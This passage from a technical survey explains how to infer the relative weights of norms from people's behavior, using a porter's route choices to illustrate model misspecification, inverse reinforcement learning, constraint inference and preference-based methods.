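A porter may enter the quiet zone without knowing it is one. Suppose this happens on a fifth of trips, and the porter otherwise has a ratio of 5.45 and a β of 2. The porter then avoids the zone on 79 percent of trips when $d$ is 3 and on 20 percent when $d$ is 6, so the analyst again infers a ratio of about 4.5. The analyst can detect the problem by looking at very short detours. When avoiding the zone takes a single wrong-side step, the fitted model predicts that the porter will avoid it 96 percent of the time, but this porter does so only 82 percent of the time. Ignorance also tends to be concentrated among particular people or in particular places, so the analyst should check whether the unexpected entries come mostly from new staff or from one badly marked door.

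People can also know the rule and misjudge the odds of breaking it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe an "illusion of control", in which people overestimate how predictable the world is. They model it by raising each probability to a power $n$ and rescaling. With $n = 2$, a one-in-eight risk of injury becomes

$$\frac{(1/8)^2}{(1/8)^2 + (7/8)^2} = \frac{1}{50}.$$

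The inferred injury weight is then 6.25 times too low. To detect this, the analyst can estimate the weight twice, once from choices that make a violation certain and once from choices that only risk one. If the second estimate is much lower, the person probably underestimates the risk.

A demonstrator's lack of skill can also make a norm look like a low priority. The simulated expert that Andrews and colleagues used always braked until it stopped when a pedestrian appeared close ahead, but the strength of the braking was random and sometimes too weak to avoid hitting the pedestrian. An analyst who looked only at outcomes would conclude that the expert gave pedestrians a modest weight. The analyst should instead judge such a driver by the decision to brake, using a model of how well the driver can carry it out.

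### Habit and short horizons

A porter who repeats the last trip's route out of habit isn't weighing the norms against each other. Suppose the porter chooses a route only on every second trip and repeats it on the next. The twenty trips then contain only ten decisions, split four to one at one detour length and one to four at the other. If the length of the detour made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 21 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for twenty independent trips. The fitted ratio is still 4.5, but the record is poor evidence that the porter responds to $d$ at all. A sign of habit is that, among trips with the same $d$, the route taken on the previous trip helps predict the route taken on the next.

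A short planning horizon distorts the inferred ratio. A porter who looks only four steps ahead never counts more than four wrong-side steps. With a true ratio of 4.5, this porter would take a detour of any length, and the analyst would infer a ratio above the longest recorded detour. A sign of this problem is that choices respond to $d$ only up to some length. The porter in the record responds differently to three steps and six, so their horizon must be longer than three steps.

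All the standard models also assume that people discount later costs at a constant rate, if at all. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points to a large literature suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is about to happen. A porter who discounts this way may set out intending to take the detour, then cut through the quiet zone when he reaches the door. A consistent planner changes course only after learning something new, so reversals without new information are evidence against the model.

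### Priorities that change with context

A porter who works day and night shifts equally often, with a ratio of 6 at night and 3 by day, would produce the same splits as the one who avoids the chapel on half the detours. The analyst would again infer a ratio of 4.5, which is wrong on both shifts, and a β that is too low. Fitting day and night separately would recover the two ratios. Such changes are plausible, since the weights in Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma also varied with the story.

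However, an analyst who sorts twenty trips in ten different ways will probably find a difference somewhere by chance. It is safer to choose the contexts in advance, or to confirm a surprising difference on new trips.

Sometimes the rules change while the weights stay the same. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a patient who first forbids an AI agent to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. In the paper's logic, the later permission makes an exception to the broader prohibition. If she then forbids all sharing again, the new prohibition cancels the permission. The order and scope of her instructions settle each conflict, without any weights. An analyst who pooled the agent's behavior from all three periods would infer that it gave her privacy only moderate weight, even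 though it had obeyed her throughout. Before fitting the model, the analyst should find out when the instructions changed and split the behavioral data at those points.

### What theory says about a wrong model

Inferring norm weights is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behavior. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when an IRL method assumes one model of behavior and the demonstrator follows another. They treat an inferred reward as correct if it gives the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. Their results assume unlimited data.

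If the model assumes perfect optimality, any error about how demonstrators behave can change the inferred ranking of policies, and the inferred norm weights are vulnerable in the same way. For the softmax over actions, in both the causal-entropy version and the version that plans with an ordinary minimum, a wrong β is the only error that leaves the ranking intact. A wrong β also preserves the ratios between norm weights, because it rescales them all together, but only if the analyst leaves that scale free. If the analyst fixes both β and $w_B$, the inferred ratio depends on β. From situation 1 alone, it would be 3.69 with β set to 2 and 5.77 with β set to 0.5.

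The ordinary-minimum version has a second guarantee. If the demonstrator's most frequent action is always a best one, the inferred reward has the right best policies. This does not ensure that the norm weights are right. Suppose a porter has a ratio of 4.5 and a constant error rate of 20 percent, and the analyst watches detours of 3 and 30 steps. The softmax fits the two splits exactly with a ratio of 16.5, which gives the right best route in both situations but is nearly four times too high. The guarantee also requires the model to reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, which two weights can do for two situations but usually not for twenty.

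The most alarming results concern the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that even a tiny error in γ or in the transition probabilities makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, and rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

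The proof for γ relies on potential shaping, which adds a term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a path, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so they never affect behavior. If the analyst's discount factor is $\gamma'$ instead, the total is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

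The second part does affect behavior, and a large enough $\Phi$ can make it outweigh everything else, no matter how small the difference between $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ is.

An unrestricted reward function can contain any $\Phi$, but a weighted sum of fixed violation costs usually can't. Skalse and Abate note that their positive results hold under any restriction on the rewards, but negative results like this one may not. If different weight ratios always produce different behavior, and the plausible ratios are bounded, a small enough error in γ or the odds causes only a small error in the inferred ratio. How small the error in γ or the odds has to be depends on how late the violations occur.

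The problem arises again when two norms together behave like a shaping term. Suppose one norm forbids crossing to the wrong side of the corridor and another forbids crossing back. On a trip that starts and ends on the right side, each crossing to the wrong side is matched by a crossing back, so without discounting only the sum of the two weights matters. An analyst who wrongly sets γ to 0.99 would give the crossing back a slightly smaller penalty the longer the porter stays on the wrong side. The fit would then appear to separate the two weights, but only because of the error in γ.

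Errors about the odds follow a similar pattern. An error leaves the ranking of policies intact only if it has the same effect as a change in β. For example, a porter may have to choose between a risk of breaking norm A and a risk of breaking norm B. A porter who estimates every risk at half its true value only looks less reliable, but one who makes that error only for the risk of entering the quiet zone changes the ratio.

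Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, even if all rewards have the same size. This version of the theorem requires the analyst to consider every possible reward of that size, so it doesn't apply when the analyst infers only a handful of norm weights. A milder form of the problem remains when a porter chooses almost at random, because a few different trips can then reverse the apparent priority.

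Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They do construct tiny biases that lead to huge errors, but the construction needs continuous actions and changes the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the observed actions. That could in principle happen with steering angles, but not with a choice between two routes. Their main result bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$, which for an analyst of norms are the weights:

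$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's true policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and $c$ is a lower bound on how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as the parameters change. The result holds if this bound applies everywhere and the data determine the parameters uniquely.

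This bound is closer to what an analyst of norms wants, because it concerns the weights themselves. For the porter, with β at 0.924 and the ratio known to lie between 3 and 6, $c$ is 0.047. A divergence of 0.01 between the true and assumed behavior then allows a typical error of up to 0.65 in the ratio. If the ratio could be anything up to 100, $c$ would be practically zero and the bound would be too large to be useful. The paper's bound on how mistaken odds affect the divergence is also loose. With two actions, γ at 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, it is 40,000 times the error in the odds.

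The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues gave simulated agents false beliefs or short-sighted preferences in three grid worlds, and the error in the inferred reward grew slowly as the agents' behavior diverged from the assumed model. They also recorded ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The reward error fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play toward the way these people played. But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, so none tested whether using a wrong model leads to mistaking one weight for another.

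### When no demonstrator is optimal

In the method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the analyst specifies an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, and it doesn't use a model of error.

We can adapt this to the porter by setting one limit for each situation, in wrong-side steps per trip. The analyst has to choose these limits, and the result depends heavily on them. With $w_B$ at 1 and a ratio $w$ between 3 and 6, the porter's average excess is $0.2(w-3)$ in situation 1 and $0.2(6-w)$ in situation 2. If both limits are 0.6, the method keeps every ratio from 3 to 6. If both are 0.3, it keeps only 4.5, and if both are 0.2, it keeps none.

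The guarantees all assume that the limits don't exclude the true reward. Given this, Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards. They also bound how suboptimal the truly best behavior could be under any remaining reward. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behavior. It can also be small when all the demonstrators are poor if, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact limit that rules it out.

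These results hold for norm weights, because restricting the rewards only removes candidates. But the bound applies to behavior, not to the ratio between weights, and every ratio between 3 and 6 gives the same best behavior in the porter's two situations. Another theorem gives conditions under which a demonstrator who visits new states is certain to shrink the set of candidates. It doesn't hold for norm weights, because new states can pose the same trade-off as old ones, as a second corridor with a three-step detour would.

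Kim and colleagues also construct data on which a maximum-entropy method with preset values of β stays wrong by a constant amount, even though their own bound is arbitrarily small. For example, for the porter with detours of 3 and 30 steps, the softmax gave a ratio of 16.5, while limits of 0.3 and 5.1 would give exactly the true ratio, 4.5. But those limits are the porter's true shortfalls, which the analyst can calculate only by already knowing the ratio. If the analyst sets a limit too low, the method can return a single wrong ratio without warning.

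### A checking procedure

A sensible first check uses simulated porters whose weights are known. The analyst generates records with the same situations and number of trips as the real record, fits each one, and compares the results with the true weights. With a true ratio of 4.5 and a β of 0.924, estimates from twenty trips should have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. If they don't center near 4.5, the code probably has an error. If they depend on where the search started, the situations can't determine the weights. The analyst should then give the simulated porters a dislike of walking or an extra norm and test whether the later checks detect the change.

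An analyst can also calibrate the model on real people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that many combinations of reward and planning method explain the same behavior, and it recommends collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards. An analyst could have the porters play a routing game with announced penalties, model the errors they make, and use that error model to interpret their real trips. This assumes that they make the same kinds of errors at work as in the game.

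The next check compares predicted and observed violations of each norm within each situation, and then by shift, person and previous trip. Comparing totals cannot test the model, because the fitting procedure adjusts each free weight until the predicted and observed totals agree. For the porter's original record, even the comparison by situation is uninformative, because two parameters fit two proportions exactly.

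The analyst therefore needs to leave some situations out of the fitting, preferably ones where avoiding a violation of one norm requires more or less violation of another than in the fitted situations. The table lists four such situations and, for each, an alternative explanation that people's behavior there could support over the fitted model.

| Held-out choice | Fitted model: trips avoiding the quiet zone | Rival explanation | Rival's prediction |
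|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quiet-zone step or 4 wrong-side steps | 61% | Constant error rate of 20%, with a ratio above 4 | 80% |
| 1 quiet-zone step or 1 wrong-side step | 96% | The porter is unaware of the zone on a fifth of trips | 82% |
| 1 quiet-zone step or 8 wrong-side steps that take no extra time | 4% | Half the cost of a wrong-side step was lost time | 61% |
| 2 quiet-zone steps or 8 wrong-side steps | 72% | The porter minds entering the zone, not how long it takes | 4% |

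On fifty trips with $d = 4$, the fitted model predicts that the porter avoids the quiet zone about 31 times (61 percent), and the constant error rate predicts 40. Ten trips wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart, because the fitted model would produce eight or more avoidances 19 percent of the time. The 61 percent is uncertain, since ratios between 3 and 6, each with its best β, give predictions from 39 to 73 percent. Only a result outside that range counts clearly against the model.

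Passing this check would not show whether porters are avoiding wrong-side steps or lost time. If wrong-side steps still take extra time at $d = 4$, a porter who dislikes walking also avoids the quiet zone on 61 percent of trips. The third choice in the table separates the two explanations because its extra time is not tied to wrong-side steps.

Good predictions don't show that every weight is right, either. In a simulated control problem, *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) fixed three reward coefficients at 1 when their true values were 8, 3 and 8. Performance hardly dropped, because the data barely depended on those three features. For the same reason, the weight of a norm that rarely conflicts with others could be badly wrong.

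Finally, the analyst refits the record under other assumptions. With γ at 0.99, the porter's ratio falls from 4.5 to 4.4. Counting four equivalent variants of the detour separately lowers it to 3.0, and assuming a constant error rate allows any value between 3 and 6. If the penalty grows with the square of the number of wrong-side steps, the fitted weight rises to 22.5, but in a different unit, so the analyst should instead compare the detour length at which the porter switches, which moves only from 4.5 to 4.7 steps.

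The report should give ranges and the assumptions behind them. For the porter, the ratio is between 3 and 6 if the violation is the only penalty for a wrong-side step, and between 6 and 12 if lost time makes up half the penalty.

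## Choosing between this model and its alternatives

The minimum-violation model needs a list of norms, a record in which they conflict, and enough knowledge of the world to work out what else the demonstrator could have done. An analyst who lacks one of these can use other methods. They make different assumptions about the demonstrator, and most don't measure how important each norm is.

### A reward without named norms

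Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts to maximize reward. It returns a reward for each state, or a weight for each feature of a state, but no norms.

In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue that such a reward can't capture norms that depend on the past. Their example is a robot caring for a sick person. The robot should give care if the person's latest signal gave consent, and withhold care if it withdrew consent. The state records the current signal, if there is one, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six states. Each signal has a probability of 0.1 per step, so on 80 percent of steps there is no signal and the robot has to go by the last one.

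A norm planner demonstrated the right behavior in 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. Ng and Russell's original algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning then inferred a reward with a separate value for each of the six states. In each of 500 trials, a robot acting on the inferred reward did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 percent of steps.

The algorithm failed because it attached rewards to states alone, not because the state lacked memory, as Kasenberg and colleagues claim. The state includes the robot's last action, so the robot can follow the norm by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating that action. But the robot's action affects only the next state's record of whether it gave care, not the next signal, so any reward for states alone makes the same action best in all six states. The robot then always gives care or never does, which is wrong about half the time. A reward for combinations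 of state and action could have produced the right behavior, although the robot would repeat any mistake until the next signal, about five steps on average.

The argument would work if the state left out the last action. Even then, a critic could suggest adding the person's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer would need to know in advance which past facts will matter, and that this is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Storing the whole history wouldn't help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice.

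This is a good reply when the norms are unknown. But when the analyst has a list of norms, each norm's automaton already records the relevant facts, so a reward over the states of the product MDP can express temporal norms too. Scheutz and Little point to reward machines, which are automata that output rewards as they change state. These can represent a norm that depends on history, as long as a finite automaton can track that history.

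The minimum-violation model is a special case of this approach, in which the reward must be a weighted sum of violations. This restriction greatly reduces the data needed. With ten norms in the supermarket example, the analyst would fit nine ratios and β instead of a value for each of about 447,000 product states. But an unrestricted reward can capture motives other than the listed norms. If the porter dislikes passing the chapel, the fitted reward would probably be low near the chapel, whereas the two-norm model would wrongly lower the weight on the quiet zone.

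Kasenberg and colleagues also ran the reverse test, inferring norms from a demonstrator that had none. The demonstrator moved around a 4 × 4 grid with a random reward in each cell, and 20 percent of its moves did not go as intended. In many of the 50 trials, an agent following the inferred norms earned almost as much as the demonstrator. The best behavior in such a grid is probably, for the most part, to head for a high-reward cell and stay near it, which a short formula can describe.

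Kasenberg and colleagues take this as support for what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is predicting something's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The result is also a reason for caution when analyzing people, because a set of norms can fit the behavior of someone who follows none of them.

The two tests aren't a full comparison. In the care scenario, Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run their own method for inferring norms, which they expected to take a long time to find such a complex formula. Inverse reinforcement learning is still the better choice for an analyst who has no list of norms and mainly wants to predict or imitate behavior in the same surroundings.

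### Rules that the demonstrator never breaks

Constraint inference assumes that the demonstrator pursues a goal within limits. The strictest version assumes that the demonstrator never crosses those limits, so the analyst looks for behavior that would have helped reach the goal but never occurs in the record, and infers that a rule forbids it.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses this idea to learn temporal-logic formulas without a template. The analyst supplies the task reward and demonstrations that contain no violations. The method then alternates between two algorithms. The first searches for a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many trajectories as possible from previously trained policies violate. The second trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can under that formula.

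In one of their four simulated tasks, an agent had to stay away from red regions at all times and from blue regions until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned this formula:

$$(\mathrm{G}\,(\text{red} > 0.205) \wedge \text{blue} > 0.267)\ \mathrm{U}\ (\text{green} < 0.081)$$

Each color stands for the distance to the nearest region of that color. The true limits were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. In this example, trajectories that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule 1.3 percent of the time.

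The results were worse when the policies' own failures to obey the learned formula also counted. The violation rate in the same task rose to 32.5 percent, still lower than for any of the five rival methods. In new environments, the rivals broke the rules in more than 85.9 percent of runs, with one exception. Cho and colleagues' method did better than the rivals in every task, but its violation rate was 63.3 percent when a robot gripper had to insert a peg into holes at unfamiliar angles. They attribute this partly to the training method, which lets a policy trade some violations for reward.

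This approach would fail on the porter's record, because a single violation in the demonstrations rules out a formula, and the porter broke both norms. The search could accept (G ¬quiet) ∨ (G right), which requires the porter to keep at least one norm on every trip. The porter did so on all twenty trips, but the formula doesn't show which norm matters more to the porter.

A looser version of constraint inference allows violations up to a budget. Suppose the porter may enter the quiet zone on up to half of all trips and otherwise minimizes wrong-side steps. If three-step and six-step detours are equally common, the porter does best by entering the zone only when the detour takes six steps, as would a porter with a weight ratio between 3 and 6. The two models make different predictions when the mix of detours changes. The porter with weights would always go through the quiet zone if every detour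 took six steps, and never if every detour took three. The porter with a budget would go through on half the trips in either case. A budget suits a rule that limits a total, such as a yearly allowance of sick days.

Several demonstrators may share the same rules but have different tastes. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer one set of forbidden states for everyone and separate preference weights for each type of person, without labels showing who produced which trajectory. They tested the method on 20 trajectories through a small grid, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The mean squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. A run took 0.69 seconds, compared with 0.29 and 8.90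 seconds for the earlier methods.

Separating the two types doesn't seem to account for most of that improvement. In a test over 50 datasets, the constraint error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two. The second type raised the log-likelihood by 0.033 per trajectory, or about 0.7 for 20 trajectories. Akaike's criterion requires a gain of more than 1 for each added parameter, and the second type adds several, so an analyst with one such dataset would keep the single type.

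The method considers a state as a possible constraint only if no demonstrator ever entered it, so it marks some harmless places as forbidden just because nobody had a reason to go there. With two types, about 13 percent of the tiles it marked were actually allowed. Shah and colleagues say the method can't infer soft constraints, such as a speed limit that people occasionally break. The porter entered the quiet zone ten times, so the method wouldn't consider the zone as a possible constraint. The grouping of demonstrators is still worth borrowing, because an analyst with trips from many porters could fit norm weights to each group.

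In Deane and Ray's *Symplex*, later rules can override earlier ones. It finds an action that its current policy favors but the experts never take, then generalizes from it to a readable rule. In a traffic simulation, it learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a 10 × 10 grid with a pothole in the road. With hard constraints, the car got stuck because it could neither drive over the pothole nor leave the road. With penalties instead, it left the road briefly and continued to its goal.

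The car gave priority to avoiding the pothole because newer rules carry larger penalties. If the system had learned the pothole rule first, leaving the road would have carried the larger penalty, and the car might have driven over the pothole. The penalties depend on the order of the lessons as well as on the experts' priorities. This makes sense when each new lesson corrects the earlier ones, but an analyst shouldn't interpret the penalties as measures of how important each rule is to the experts.

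Some methods learn soft constraints without stating any rule. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns from recorded traffic how typical each small movement of a car is, then plans trajectories that avoid untypical movements. In its reported results, 0.0 percent of the planned movements violated the learned soft constraint. But the planner enforces that same constraint, so the figure doesn't show that the constraint matches the drivers' own rules. Avoiding untypical movements can also exclude some that are rare but not wrong.

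### Asking people to compare

An analyst who can ask questions may not need a planner. The analyst could ask the porter to choose between one step in the quiet zone and $d$ steps on the wrong side. The softmax for two routes gives the probability of each answer, and the analyst can fit $w$ and β as before. If the porter answers consistently, four well-chosen questions can locate a switching point between 1 and 15 steps. This method assumes that people act on the priorities they state.

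Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, fit weights to comparisons of whole trajectories. An expert writes the task as a formula in signal temporal logic, and the method finds weights for its parts that put as many pairs as possible in the preferred order. It needs no model of the person or the environment. For two norms joined by "and", the score of a trajectory is

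$$r = \min(w_A r_A,\; w_B r_B),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the norms' robustness values, which are negative for violations. The weights can't change the sign of $r$, so a trajectory that satisfies the formula always ranks above one that violates it, even if the person preferred the second. This is a useful guarantee when people are poor judges of safety. It doesn't help in a norm conflict, where every option violates the formula.

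A weighted minimum also treats conflicts differently from a weighted sum, because only the worst weighted violation counts. If violations are measured in steps, both scores predict the same switch on the porter's two-route trips. They differ when the options are ten steps of either kind alone or six of each. The (6, 6) compromise is then best under the minimum at equal weights, but no weights make it best under a sum. An analyst whose demonstrators often compromise could therefore try the weighted minimum.

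In the first of the paper's two experiments, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. Five pairwise preferences were enough to determine a route, and reversing one of them produced a different route.

The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five parts, including starting position, lap times and pit stops. Karagulle and colleagues fitted its weights to the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested them on 2025. Among drivers who finished, the fitted weights put 92.9 percent of the training pairs and 81.7 percent of the test pairs in the right order. Picking the best of 10,000 random sets of weights averaged 86.7 percent on the training pairs and 82.5 percent on the test pairs, so the fitted weights matched past races better but didn't improve the predictions.

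With non-finishers included, accuracy was 85.3 percent on both training and test pairs. When Karagulle and colleagues left lap times out of the formula, training accuracy rose to 90.2 percent but test accuracy fell to 64.74 percent. So an incomplete formula can fit old data well and still predict badly, as with the porter's missing chapel rule. The experiment also used finishing orders rather than human preferences, so it tests the fitting method more than its use on people.

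The paper also proposes fitting weights to demonstrations by maximizing their total weighted robustness. This would not work for the porter. All twenty trips violate the formula, so their scores are negative, and the best fit makes both weights as small as allowed. The criterion does not compare the chosen route with the one the porter rejected.

A formula's structure can also limit which preferences its weights can express. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions joined by "and" and four trajectories that satisfy both. The weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings of those trajectories. Joining two copies of the formula with "or" keeps its logical meaning and adds weights that make all 24 rankings possible, but joining them with "and" doesn't help.

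The robot's navigation formula failed a test on twelve similar trajectories that would have guaranteed it could produce every ranking of them, although a formula can fail that test and still produce them all. If a fitted formula can't match someone's comparisons, the analyst should try a different form of the formula before deciding that the person is inconsistent.

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a formula. It assumes that the person sorts sequences of events into a limited number of ranks, some of which may be incomparable. For each pair of sequences, the person can prefer one, be indifferent, or say that the two can't be compared. The method returns a partial order over the ranks and an automaton that assigns a rank to each sequence.

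Deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. But Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time if the comparisons cover enough distinctions. In their example, the owner of a robot bee that pollinates flowers most prefers that it start with tulips and then visit another kind. The algorithm found the correct automaton for nine of ten random samples, in about 29 seconds, when each of 700 sequences was compared with a third of the others. It succeeded on all ten when each sequence was compared with half of the others.

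Comparing 700 sequences in this way requires more than 80,000 answers, which is more than anyone could give. The algorithm still succeeded on nine samples with 200 sequences, each compared with half of the others, but that takes about 10,000 answers. The method also assumes that every answer is correct. It might suit large collections of existing ratings in which the goals are unknown. It would be cumbersome for the porter, because the automaton would need separate states to count the steps of each kind.

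### Learning obligations directly from actions

Scheutz and Little's method uses neither rewards nor weights. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the method treats that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it treats all of those actions as permitted. It treats any action that nobody takes as forbidden, unless someone gives evidence to the contrary. The method assumes that all the demonstrators obey the same norms without exception, and that the result of every action is certain.

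The method was tested on fetching a basket in a simulated supermarket. Of the 437 states, 349 remained after excluding inaccessible states and the goal. From 1,000 demonstrations, the method found a single obligatory action in 278 of these states, about 80 percent. A robot restricted to obligatory and permitted actions completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner committed more than 50 norm violations per episode early in training.

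The difference in learning speed is partly due to the 1,000 demonstrations, which the ordinary learner didn't have. They came from an agent that had trained for 2,500 episodes with a penalty for each violation. Many of the "obligations" are probably just steps on that agent's preferred path to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the method labels obligatory may only be the best available.

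A second algorithm infers more general duties from the places that several trajectories have in common. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave. Paying is a norm, but getting a basket could easily be a convenience, and two trips are too few to distinguish between them.

The method would classify both of the porter's routes as permitted, because the porter took each at least once in both situations. It would ignore the shift from eight trips to two, which is the only evidence of priorities in the record. After the first trip alone, it would have classified the route taken as obligatory, even though that route broke a norm. The method is a better choice for quickly training a robot to act like careful demonstrators in one familiar place.

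### A guide by situation

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the record contains conflicts between norms. If everyone obeyed every norm, no method can recover their priorities from it, and the analyst has to ask for comparisons or wait for conflicts to occur. The choice then depends on whether the analyst can work out the alternatives to each observed choice. A complete world model is necessary only when there are too many alternatives to list, or when an early choice affects later ones.

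| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known norms, conflicts in the record, a world model | Minimum-violation model | A missing norm or cost distorts the weights |
| Known norms, conflicts in the record, no world model but few options per choice | Softmax over the listed options | The person had an option the analyst left out |
| Known norms, no conflicts in the record, people willing to answer | Comparisons of violations | People act differently from what they say |
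| Unknown norms, demonstrators who comply, a known task reward | Constraint inference | Coincidences look like rules |
| Unknown norms, violations in the record | Inverse reinforcement learning | The reward doesn't identify any norms |
| A robot to train in one place, demonstrators who comply | Direct learning of obligations and permissions | The robot doesn't know what to do in unfamiliar states |

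When both behavior and answers are available, they are worth fitting separately before pooling. If the porter's trips imply a ratio of 4.5 and his or her answers imply 9, the difference may mean that wrong-side steps slow the porter down, which the porter ignored when answering. If the two ratios agree, the analyst can fit one ratio to all the data, with a separate β for trips and for answers.

Methods with named norms have a clear advantage if the analyst must explain the result. With the minimum-violation model, an analyst can explain a trip through the quiet zone by saying that the detour would have taken six wrong-side steps, and that the porter treats one quiet-zone step as about equal to 4.5 wrong-side steps. A learned formula also gives a readable reason for keeping a rule, but not for breaking one. An unrestricted reward predicts the same trip without reference to any norm.

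A readable explanation can still be wrong about the porter's motives, just as the inferred norms were wrong about the demonstrator's motives on the grid. If the explanation will be used to judge a particular person, the analyst should also ask that person why they took the route.
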